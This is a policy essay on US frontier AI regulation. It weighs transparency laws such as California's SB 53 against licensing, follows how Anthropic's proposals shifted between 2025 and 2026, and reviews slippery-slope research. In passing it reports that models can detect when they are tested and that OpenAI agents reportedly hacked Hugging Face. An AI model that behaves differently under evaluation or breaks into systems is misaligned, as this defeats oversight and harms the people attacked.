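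The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, recommends a scenario called *AI 2040*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it is safe. His plan also calls for radical transparency about AI development, as part of a deal that both countries could verify. Someone can therefore think transparency laws are far too weak and still want much more transparency.

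### Calls for licensing in autumn 2026

Some recent proposals ask for licensing by name. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in the British parliament on September 7 called for licensing requirements for advanced AI and a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. In Washington that month, Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The article does not report him using the word "licence", but both agencies approve designs before anyone may use them.

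The most detailed call for licensing is an opinion piece published on October 13. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) calls on Congress to require a federal licence before any frontier developer can go public. To get one, a company would need independent evaluation before deployment, insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms, and contracts that could not override an official order to pause training or deployment. Companies that are already public, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

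The piece has a better argument for licensing than the tobacco case. Fines, insurance and lawsuits all depend on a company being able to pay for the harm afterwards. If a chemical plant explodes, a company or insurer can usually compensate the victims. No company could pay for an existential catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to sue it. A fine after the release, even one much larger than California's $1 million, would do little to deter a company that believed it would either succeed or destroy everything, including itself. Only rules that apply before the release can work for harms of this kind.

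Whether this justifies a licence depends on how likely such harms are and whether an agency could recognise them in advance. The piece's historical evidence is weaker, because it says that licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them but gives no figures on safety or on what those industries lost. It also says licensing "must not become a lever for any administration to extract favors", but proposes no safeguard against this, the abuse that the Cato Institute and the James Madison Institute fear.

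### Replies to the complaint

Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the law binds companies to their own commitments, as ARI acknowledges. A company that weakens its framework must also justify the change publicly. An established developer is therefore less likely to promise "essentially nothing", because it would have to explain to customers and journalists why it was abandoning its safeguards. This argument is weaker for a company that never promised much.

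California may also have been unable to pass a stronger law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and even the Stanford essay says that disclosure may have been all that lawmakers could realistically achieve. According to the California State Senate, SB 53 draws on the recommendations of the working group that Newsom appointed after the veto. If the alternative was no law, SB 53's gaps were not a reason to oppose it. ARI did not argue that California should have rejected the bill, but it was concerned that Congress might adopt the same compromise for the whole country.

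A harder problem for the argument from short timelines is that an agency needs some way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In June 2025 the California report described techniques for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc", and noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them. An agency with poor tests might approve dangerous models and delay safe ones. MIRI could answer that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, nobody should release it. That answer is consistent, but it supports a halt rather than a licensing system that regularly approves models.

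The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found it too early to assess in detail how requirements like California's would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves, so the effects of the new laws don't yet show whether transparency is enough. Someone who expects dangerous systems in ten years can wait for better evidence, but someone who expects them in two would say that waiting is the delay they were warning about.

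### The next steps that both camps expect

ARI wants Congress to add the powers that SB 53 lacks, and each resembles something that opponents of regulation fear.

| What ARI would add | The corresponding fear | Could an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | More compliance work, which favours companies with the most lawyers | No |
| Minimum safety standards | Large companies shape tests that newcomers must pass | Only if developers must show compliance first |
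| Agency power to update the rules | Small duties accumulate without a new vote in Congress | No |
| Emergency authority | A later administration misuses its control over companies | Probably, if the danger is imminent |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the worry about regulating models as one of "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards". ARI asks for such standards, while some other advocates ask for licensing. ARI is recommending these steps rather than predicting them, but campaigning for a policy makes it somewhat more likely. An opponent of SB 53 could accept ARI's list as a forecast of what legislators will consider next and disagree only about whether those steps are desirable.

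The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, resembles the list. It would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also license the organizations that assess AI companies, but not the models.

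Neither ARI's list nor those parts of the bill amount to licensing, since a developer could still release a model without waiting for officials. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for "pre-deployment evaluation gates". That request is closer to licensing. If a model that failed the evaluation could not be sold, the gate would be what Perault said he hears as licensing.

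Agreement about the next steps doesn't show that transparency laws cause them. WLRN links the 2026 bills particularly to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. An opponent of SB 53 might expect reporting duties to backfire by supplying evidence for stricter regulation. The call for licensing in Common Dreams uses a company's disclosures as evidence that Congress must act, but they came from a prospectus for investors, not from a report under a state AI law.

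Opponents of SB 53 fear that it will lead to many more laws, while ARI fears that Congress might set a weak federal standard and then not update it for a long time. The history of tobacco regulation gives some support to ARI's fear, since the weak federal rules of the 1960s displaced stronger state efforts.

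## The case for transparency first and binding rules later

Supporters of transparency first agree with safety advocates that frontier AI may eventually need binding rules, and with opponents of licensing that a poorly targeted rule could do a lot of damage. They would therefore start with disclosure and use the evidence to decide whether to adopt stricter rules.

### Why start with disclosure

The argument applies to a plausible risk that nobody can yet describe precisely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict rule would cost society 10 units and prevent 30 units of harm if lawmakers aimed it at the right danger, but none otherwise. If they have a one in four chance of aiming correctly, the rule prevents 7.5 units on average and isn't worth its cost. If two years of reports cost 1 unit and raise that chance to three in four, the rule prevents 22.5 units on average for a total cost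 of 11. But the gain disappears if a little more than half of the harm would happen during those two years, which is why people who expect dangerous AI soon find the argument unconvincing.

The position appeals to people who disagree about much else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) appeared on October 16, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. An AI policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher wrote it together, though they had disagreed about that bill. They argued that companies rarely publish their most advanced research, so the public could either pass "clueless laws" that do harm or do nothing when a response was needed.

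They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily. A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability in a model, possibly through a government institute that kept the company's name secret. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases, which are its arguments that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. The capability announcements would provide evidence earlier than SB 53's public reports, which are due only when a model is deployed. The pair also ruled out licensing, writing that safety cases "would not be subject to regulatory approval".

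In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate by collecting information from developers, building up expert institutions, learning to test models before release and writing definitions they can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect this to burden companies very little, since taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

This is also an answer to the argument that governments must set up licensing early. In the previous section's example, the power to stop a dangerous system came two years too late because building up the agency took two years. If the agency already has its experts and tests, the only delay left is the year it takes to legislate, and the power arrives just in time, though with no margin for error.

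An opponent of licensing could reply that such an agency lacks only the power to refuse. Winter and Bullock give this reply some support. They would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they assume from the start that transformative AI will eventually require some degree of governance. Their list of measures also includes mandatory government testing, which goes further than disclosure, although testing doesn't give anyone the power to refuse unless the law attaches consequences to failing.

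The argument also assumes that disclosures contain useful evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. But he also values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, because they often reveal things that are alarming or embarrassing for the company. Disclosure may therefore work best with companies that are already fairly candid, although a government most needs to learn about the others.

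### What Anthropic proposed in 2025

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 7, 2025) presented disclosure as an interim step while companies, governments and academics developed safety standards and evaluation methods, which Anthropic thought could take months to years. It opposed rigid government standards in the meantime because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Under its proposal, large developers would publish a safety framework, certify that they followed it, and summarize their tests when they released a model. Anthropic suggested, as an example, that "large" could mean about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

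Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* calls for mild enforcement. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would have 30 days to correct them, and no authority could block a release.

Anthropic pointed out that the leading companies already did much of this voluntarily. The duties would therefore add little to their work. Anthropic argued that a law would still be useful because companies could no longer withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. When it endorsed SB 53 that September, Anthropic (2025) added that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programs.

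In the same endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but said that lawmakers "can and should build upon this progress". It worried that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power they could use to tighten the duties considerably. But none of these changes would have required developers to get approval for a model.

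### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

On June 10, 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He wanted Congress to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse releases. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

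The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computation threshold is a tenth of California's. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a critic who says that frontier models now use about 10^27 operations and that the threshold would therefore cover models far behind the frontier. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate in May that only three models exceeded 10^26, but the critic is right that the threshold is low. However, a startup that trained a model above the threshold would be exempt if its revenue and research spending were below the limits, so the low threshold mainly brings in more models from large companies.

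Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to start using an independent evaluator, who would see unredacted reports, have access to their most capable models and publish a review. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while Anthropic's evaluator would also say whether the company had judged the danger correctly.

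Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The table lists the remedies.

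| Remedy | What it would do | Is it licensing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Punish a company for deploying a model whose risks it had not adequately reduced | No, because the company can release first |
| Ban on further deployments | Stop a company from deploying more covered models until it corrects a violation | Only for that company, and only until it complies |
| Restrictions on deployed models | Limit use of a model already on the market, in extreme cases | No, this resembles a product recall |

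The framework also lists possible limits on the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy except temporary orders to address imminent catastrophes. Those orders would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to point to one of the listed violations. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, and let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. In principle, these limits address the Cato Institute's fear of political retaliation, because an official who disliked a company could not act against it without a listed violation. Some of those violations leave room for judgement, such as whether an evaluator had enough time and access, so the protection would depend partly on the courts.

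None of these options amounts to general licensing. A company that has filed its reports and passed its evaluation can release a model without waiting for approval, and the evaluator works on a regular schedule rather than before each release. The ban on further deployments comes closest, because the company can't deploy again until an authority accepts that it has fixed the problem.

Amodei's essay is closer to licensing than the framework is. The FAA approves an aircraft design before airlines may fly it, so a law modelled closely on the agency would require prior approval. The Institute for Security and Technology described the proposal as an "FAA-style testing regime". But Anthropic told lawmakers that they could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it later. The June proposals could produce anything from audited disclosure with fines to something close to a licence, depending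 on which options Congress chose.

### From release to training

Anthropic's proposals became stricter within six months. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to give evaluators inside companies nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could stop internal training and use as well as public release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and authorities could extend the wait. Anthropic was trying out a 14-day wait.

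The last principle would let authorities stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety standards for that level. According to Hot Air, an agency such as CAISI would set both the levels and the standards. That is a much larger role than in June, when one of the suggested limits would have stopped the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The power would be a development licence if developers had to prove that they met the standards before they started training, and a veto if they could start without approval and the agency had to intervene to stop them.

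Some people still thought this was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei said a pause or a ban was neither feasible nor desirable.

### Was this the plan all along?

One can read Anthropic's change of view as a step it had already announced. In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence "to determine if further regulation is warranted". In June 2026 Amodei likewise said that Anthropic had chosen transparency so that lawmakers could write targeted rules "when and if risks become more definite and their shape is more clear". After Anthropic made that choice, Mythos Preview made one of those risks definite.

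His essay also supports a less flattering reading, that disclosure was always meant to prepare the way for binding rules. Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had backed policies that "preserve optionality, tee up a fast reaction in the future" or help the world see what is coming. He added, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He seems to have wanted more from the start and settled for what legislatures would pass.

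Critics took the second view at the time. Two days after the essay, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, then lifted the restriction less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that the episode might give the company "exactly what it has wanted all along", a system in which the government must approve new models. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* predicted that Anthropic would suggest replacing the restrictions with the licensing regime it had called for "all along".

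The best evidence that Dario Amodei wanted binding rules all along is his 2023 Senate testimony. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he asked for regulatory control over the development of AI models and for a "testing and auditing regime". So he was interested in binding rules before Anthropic campaigned for transparency laws. But he said so in public, which makes it hard to argue that the later campaign was meant to hide that interest.

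Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, which suggests that Anthropic did not simply want the strictest law available. He feared that lawmakers would write the wrong requirements because Anthropic had made this mistake in its own voluntary policies. He wrote that if a company sets its safety rules too early, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while the rules miss some of the biggest risks entirely.

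Anthropic spoke up as both the evidence of danger and the political opportunity were growing, so the timing doesn't show whether it was following the evidence or waiting for its chance. In June Amodei called policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions", partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI. By November, Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

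Anthropic's 2025 reason for avoiding fixed standards also still applied in June 2026. Its estimate of the danger had changed much more than its confidence in the tests. It still described the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline and wrote that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

New evidence did precede the call for stricter rules, as the first reading requires, but it did not come from the transparency laws that were supposed to supply it. When Amodei wrote his June essay, California's law had been in force for only five months, and New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. His main example was something Anthropic had learned from its own model, and he cited nothing that officials had learned from mandatory reports.

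The two readings are compatible. Most likely, Anthropic wanted disclosure for its own sake and also expected that stricter rules would probably have to follow. It said so publicly, though more bluntly in 2026 than in 2025. A bigger weakness in its 2025 position is that it never specified what evidence would justify stricter rules. Anthropic later built the model that worried it and also decided that the time for transparency alone had passed. In September, Karpf (2026) raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

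### Conditional steps and slippery slopes

On a slippery slope, a first law leads to a result that its supporters would have rejected on the merits. In a conditional second step, supporters say openly that they would accept stricter rules if certain evidence appeared, and argue for those rules once it does. Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, so if Congress grants that power, Anthropic will have got a result it supports. Someone who opposes licensing has an ordinary disagreement with the company about whether such a power would do more good than harm.

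Some supporters of transparency laws oppose licensing. Reason Foundation, for example, praised SB 53 because it requires no approval before deployment. If the law made licensing easier to pass, the foundation would have helped bring about something it opposes, even though Anthropic welcomed the same result. A series of laws that is a conditional plan for one supporter can therefore be a slippery slope for another. Proof that Anthropic is sincere would not reassure supporters who oppose licensing, because they need to know whether the law makes it more likely.

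Two questions help to tell the cases apart. The first is whether the stricter law would have passed even if the disclosures had been reassuring. If so, the evidence did not lead to it, and the first law may have. The second is whether the stricter law would have passed if the danger had come to light without any disclosure law. If so, the first law was not necessary. For Anthropic's own change of view, the answer to the second question is probably yes, since Anthropic would have known what Mythos Preview could do even if California had not passed SB 53.

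Supporters could make a conditional plan more credible by naming the evidence that would trigger the next step and letting someone other than the companies or the regulator judge whether that evidence had appeared. They could also give the first law an expiry date, so that the duties would lapse unless legislators found the reports useful enough to renew the law. Anthropic's 2025 proposal included none of these measures. Anthropic asked for periodic reviews of which companies the rules should cover, but did not say what findings would justify dropping the duties.

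Anthropic's 2026 framework also shows one way a first law can help a second. It recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows that law's wording. SB 53 supplied some of the legal language for a law that would let the government block models, though it was not the reason Anthropic supports that power.

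## How one law can make a stricter law more likely

Someone who likes SB 53 but opposes licensing needs to know whether SB 53 makes licensing more likely. Legal scholars, economists and psychologists have studied the same problem in other fields, such as gun control and euthanasia. Their work helps separate sound slippery-slope arguments from weak ones, but it can't measure how likely a particular law is to lead to another.

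### When the argument is sound

A careful speaker who makes a slippery-slope argument claims only that a first step makes later steps more likely. Most critical thinking textbooks call the argument a fallacy, and it is one if the speaker claims that the first step must lead to the last. The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, mean only that accepting one argument, and the action it supports, makes people more likely to accept the next. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), similarly defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will make a decision you oppose.

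The words "other people" matter because those who support a transparency law today may not control a later vote on licensing. Volokh makes this point in answer to a common argument that we may as well take the good law now, since if we can refuse licensing today, we can refuse it tomorrow. He says the two uses of "we" refer to different groups. A transparency law might pass with votes from people who want licensing and people who want only disclosure. At the next vote, those who want only disclosure may no longer have the numbers to stop those who want licensing.

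Frederick Schauer, whose 1985 article "Slippery Slopes" began much of the legal debate, stressed that a slippery-slope argument rests on a prediction. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, illustrates his point with income tax. The federal government's taxing power could in theory allow a 100 percent tax, but nobody has a reason to impose one, so the possibility is not a good argument against income tax. AI licensing is different because some researchers and members of Congress already want it. Schauer still thought many slippery-slope claims were greatly exaggerated.

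Schauer and Volokh disagree about whether a clear line between two policies keeps the first from leading to the second. In a passage Volokh quotes, Schauer wrote that a slippery-slope claim requires either imprecise language or people with a limited grasp of the distinction. If he is right, the slippery-slope objection to SB 53 is weak, since anyone can understand the difference between publishing a report and waiting for permission. Volokh replies with the example of gun registration. Everyone can tell registration from confiscation, but registration makes confiscation easier by giving the police a list of houses to search. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. Schauer was writing chiefly about judges, who have to explain how a new decision fits earlier ones. Legislators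 don't have to do this, so Volokh's broader view seems the better guide here.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who is more sceptical, argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that even when a slippery slope argument is cogent, one can usually find a better argument that captures the same insight. For example, someone who fears that New York's new office will keep adding reporting duties can object to its power to make rules and propose an amendment. That approach works for a fault in the law itself, but it doesn't help someone who worries about what a different legislature will do in five years.

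### What people find convincing

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, tested whether people treat all slippery slope arguments as equally bad. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each read four arguments, about identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. They rated each from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). The researchers varied whether the feared outcome seemed likely and whether it was very bad or moderately bad. In one version of the euthanasia argument, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write, and the feared outcome was "medical murder". In the mildest version, most patients were unconcerned, and the feared outcome was that some would feel their lives were less worthwhile.

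Both the likelihood and the badness of the outcome affected the students' ratings (F(1,239) = 22.26 and 28.71, both p < 0.001). Ratings were highest when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither. Decision theory also predicts that likelihood should matter more as the outcome gets worse, because it multiplies the probability of an outcome by its harm. The experiment found no significant effect of this kind. Corner and colleagues attributed this to their sample size and said they had found the effect in later work.

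Their second experiment tested how slippage might happen. Sixty students read about a dispute over which parts of Finland deserved protection for their natural beauty, based on how many large animal species lived there. Some learned that a site with 194 species had qualified, and others that a site with 218 had. The researchers then asked about a site with 179. They expected the students told about the 194-species site to be more willing to say the new one qualified, and to find a slippery-slope argument about it more convincing. People's categories stretch to fit the last case they accepted. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report further experiments that support this account. Classifying similar things together made slippery-slope arguments stronger, and people's confidence in their classifications predicted how strong they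 found the arguments.

This suggests the Illinois law may do more than California's to make licensing seem like a natural extension, because an outside check before release is more like an annual audit than a document on a company's website.

The experiments show that people respond to roughly the right things in a slippery slope argument, but also to other things. They don't show that legislatures actually move from one law to a stricter one. *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, by Haigh, Wood and Stewart, reports that listeners treat such an argument as a clue to the speaker's attitude. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, add that the speaker's identity can affect how persuasive the argument seems. Their study included more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit, which ChatGPT coded for slippery-slope reasoning. PsyPost reports that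 such reasoning was more common in conservative forums than in liberal ones, and that comments using it tended to get more upvotes. An audience's readiness to believe that SB 53 leads to licensing is therefore poor evidence that it does.

### How reporting duties could help licensing pass

Money spent under a first law can reduce the cost of a stricter one. Volokh illustrates this with an invented vote on street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, three in ten think cameras cost too much. If the city proposes cameras with face recognition at the start, only 42 percent vote for it, while a proposal for cameras alone passes with 56 percent. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent, although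 nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

A reporting law would probably make a later licensing system for AI only modestly cheaper. A gun register identifies millions of owners whom the police wouldn't otherwise know about, but the leading AI companies are already well known. The expensive part of licensing would be employing experts with tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. SB 53 gives California summaries of the tests that companies run, but it doesn't create a public body that can run its own. Giving auditors access to unredacted documents would make licensing somewhat more likely, and a government testing centre would make it much more likely, even if companies used the centre voluntarily.

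Reusing definitions makes the next law easier to write. Once a statute has defined a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, a legislator who wants licensing can keep both definitions and replace the duty to publish a report with a duty to obtain approval. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for binding rules, for example, follows the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Lawmakers have also carried the threshold of 10^26 operations from one law to another. That is a weaker example, because President Biden's executive order used the figure two years before SB 53, so it would have been available even if the California bill had failed.

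A law can also change what people think is reasonable. Volokh points out that someone who knows little about the drug peyote may sensibly take the ban on it as a sign that it is dangerous. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers mentioned that Congress had enacted them. He expects this effect to be strongest when a subject is complicated, few people have firm views on it and the public trusts the lawmakers. AI safety meets at least the first condition. But the survey measured support for an existing policy, and a law might do much less to raise support for a stricter one.

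How much support a stricter law gains from an earlier one depends on why people think the earlier one was passed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of Volokh's serialisation of his article, explains that a law changes attitudes through the justification the public sees for it. Voters who think California passed SB 53 because AI companies can't be trusted with dangerous technology have a reason to support licensing, while those who think the state passed it because people deserve to know what the companies are doing have a reason to support more disclosure.

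Incident reports can cause alarm. If a company reports that it lost control of a model, legislators will want to be seen to act, and licensing may be the most visible option. This is how disclosure should work if the danger is real. A move toward licensing is more troubling when the alarm comes from the reporting itself. In the first years of a scheme, the number of reports may rise because companies are learning what to report, and a newspaper could easily present this as a rise in dangerous incidents.

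Poor compliance might also make a stricter law more likely. Volokh describes voters who would rather have no ban on marijuana but want the police to enforce any ban strictly. Similarly, some people who never wanted SB 53 may prefer a strict law to one that companies openly mock with empty safety frameworks. Reason Foundation has a related fear that useless reports will lead to "heavier tools".

Legislators could also tighten the rules in steps too small for most people to notice, such as cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, lowering the computation threshold or requiring one more test. Volokh observes that journalists rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a series, and that busy voters tend to leave small matters to experts. This works best when the people who would object aren't paying attention, but AI companies have lobbyists who read every amendment. A requirement to wait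 for approval would also be hard to pass off as a small change.

Small steps don't always lead further than large ones. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance immediately than when they had first committed minor corruption. The experiments tested individuals rather than legislatures, but they are evidence against the assumption that people always reach an extreme gradually. Similarly, Volokh writes that supporters of a higher tax may find it easier to win one fight over raising the rate from 20 to 40 percent than ten fights over two points each.

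Finally, a law creates groups that benefit from it. In 1994 California's prison guards gave $425,000 to Governor Pete Wilson, who supported longer sentences that would create jobs for thousands more guards. Illinois will soon have auditors whose income depends on its AI law. They would gain if other states required audits, or if Illinois required one before every release. They would gain from licensing only if the government agency relied on private auditors instead of doing the checks itself.

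Advocacy groups matter too, because they rarely shut down after winning a campaign. They still have staff, donors and contacts, and they look for something else to support. Volokh therefore thinks it can be rational to oppose even a modest bill because of who is behind it, if those people also want something more radical and a victory would make them look stronger. He calls this an "ad hominem heuristic" and admits that it seems ill-mannered. It is probably the best defence of David Sacks's habit of discussing Anthropic's aims rather than the contents of the laws it supports. But the heuristic also leads people to defeat good laws, including ones that most opponents of licensing would like.

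### Brakes, and why they can fail

Lawmakers who want transparency without licensing can try to block each of these routes. The table gives one possible brake for each.

| Route to licensing | Possible brake | How a later legislature could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of the next law | Enforcement only through the courts, so that no agency gains experience of judging models | Give an agency the power to make decisions itself |
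| Reuse of definitions | Closed definitions that apply to this law alone and that no agency can widen | Amend them, or copy them into a new law |
| Changed attitudes | A clause stating that the law neither creates nor supports licensing | Repeal the clause, or pass a licensing law that overrides it |
| Alarm over incidents | Confidential reports, with only anonymised findings made public | Publish the reports or hold hearings on them |
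| Tolerance of small changes | A fixed list of duties that only a new statute can extend | Delegate the power to extend it |
| New interest groups | A sunset date, on which the duties lapse unless legislators renew them | Postpone the date or delete it |

Some of these measures that make a stricter law less likely also have drawbacks. Confidential reports cause less alarm, but they also give the public less information, which defeats part of the purpose of a transparency law. A sunset date means auditors and campaigners have to argue for the law again, but it also gives them a regular chance to ask for a stricter one.

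SB 53 already has two of the limits that slow a move toward stricter law, since only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties and its incident reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's law leaves more room for stricter requirements, because the new office can add reporting duties by rule.

None of the brakes on licensing binds a later legislature. Ordinary statutes have equal legal force, and when two conflict, the newer one normally prevails. A promise in an executive order, such as the ban on licensing in the order of June 2026, is weaker still, because a president can withdraw it without Congress. Volokh considers a deal in which lawmakers allow traffic cameras but forbid fines for car owners who weren't driving. He concludes that later lawmakers could ignore the deal, though it might have some moral or political influence on them.

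That influence may be small. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission mainly wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh quotes both reports. They don't prove that the first decision led to the second, but they show that the official's assurance didn't stop the commission from adopting a ban seven years later.

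A brake, such as a clause saying "this act does not authorize licensing," can still be useful if it makes licensing harder to propose. A legislator who has to delete those words can't easily present the change as a technical correction. The deletion also gives opponents a clear warning and an objection that is easy to explain. The brake mainly protects against gradual drift toward licensing, and does much less to stop a majority that openly wants it.

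Only a higher law can stop such a majority, so Volokh argues that constitutional limits can help modest regulation pass. If courts firmly protected a right to own guns, gun owners would have less reason to fear registration. Similarly, if courts ruled that the First Amendment forbids the government to require approval before a model's release, opponents of licensing could worry less about accepting reporting duties. But Perault expects the same amendment to invalidate many of those duties, so a company that relied on it might end up subject to neither reporting nor licensing laws.

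### How reporting duties could keep licensing away

Each of the routes above has a counterpart that makes a stricter law less likely. The simplest is that a modest law may satisfy public demand. Volokh notes that blocking a moderate measure can anger voters who think something must be done, making an extreme one more likely. After the next accident, a governor who has signed an AI safety law can point to it, while one who has vetoed every bill may have to accept whatever is proposed. This protection weakens if accidents continue, because people will then say the modest law has failed.

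Disclosure might also show that the risks are low. Several years of honest reports with no serious incidents would make it harder to argue that officials must approve each model. But a year without incidents gets little press coverage, and the evidence would have to be convincing. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury, so there could be many near misses even if no incidents were reported. A state that wants its reports to reassure people has to collect reports of near misses too.

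If the reporting system works badly, people might turn against regulation altogether. Volokh suggests that ineffective or intrusive gun registration could make former supporters doubt gun control in general, and that registration could energise the groups that oppose it. An AI law that produced thousands of unread pages might have the same effects on support for AI regulation and opposition to it. Reason Foundation expects failure to bring heavier regulation, but Volokh's example suggests that it could equally bring less. Much would depend on whether voters blamed the companies or the state for the failure.

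Federal preemption could make it harder to replace a modest rule with a stricter one. If Congress adopted SB 53's duties for the whole country and barred states from going further, no state could introduce licensing. This would be a stronger limit than any clause in a state law, because a state legislature can't repeal a federal statute. Congress could, but it changes its laws slowly, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation fears a weak federal standard. Opponents of licensing would no longer have to win in fifty states, but they would risk a single defeat in Congress bringing licensing to the whole country.

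A law that combined national reporting duties with preemption would also be the kind of deal Volokh recommends, in which each side gains and loses something so that neither looks like the winner and builds momentum. Without such deals, people may reject a law that most of them consider good because enough of them fear what it might lead to. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency".

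### A worked example

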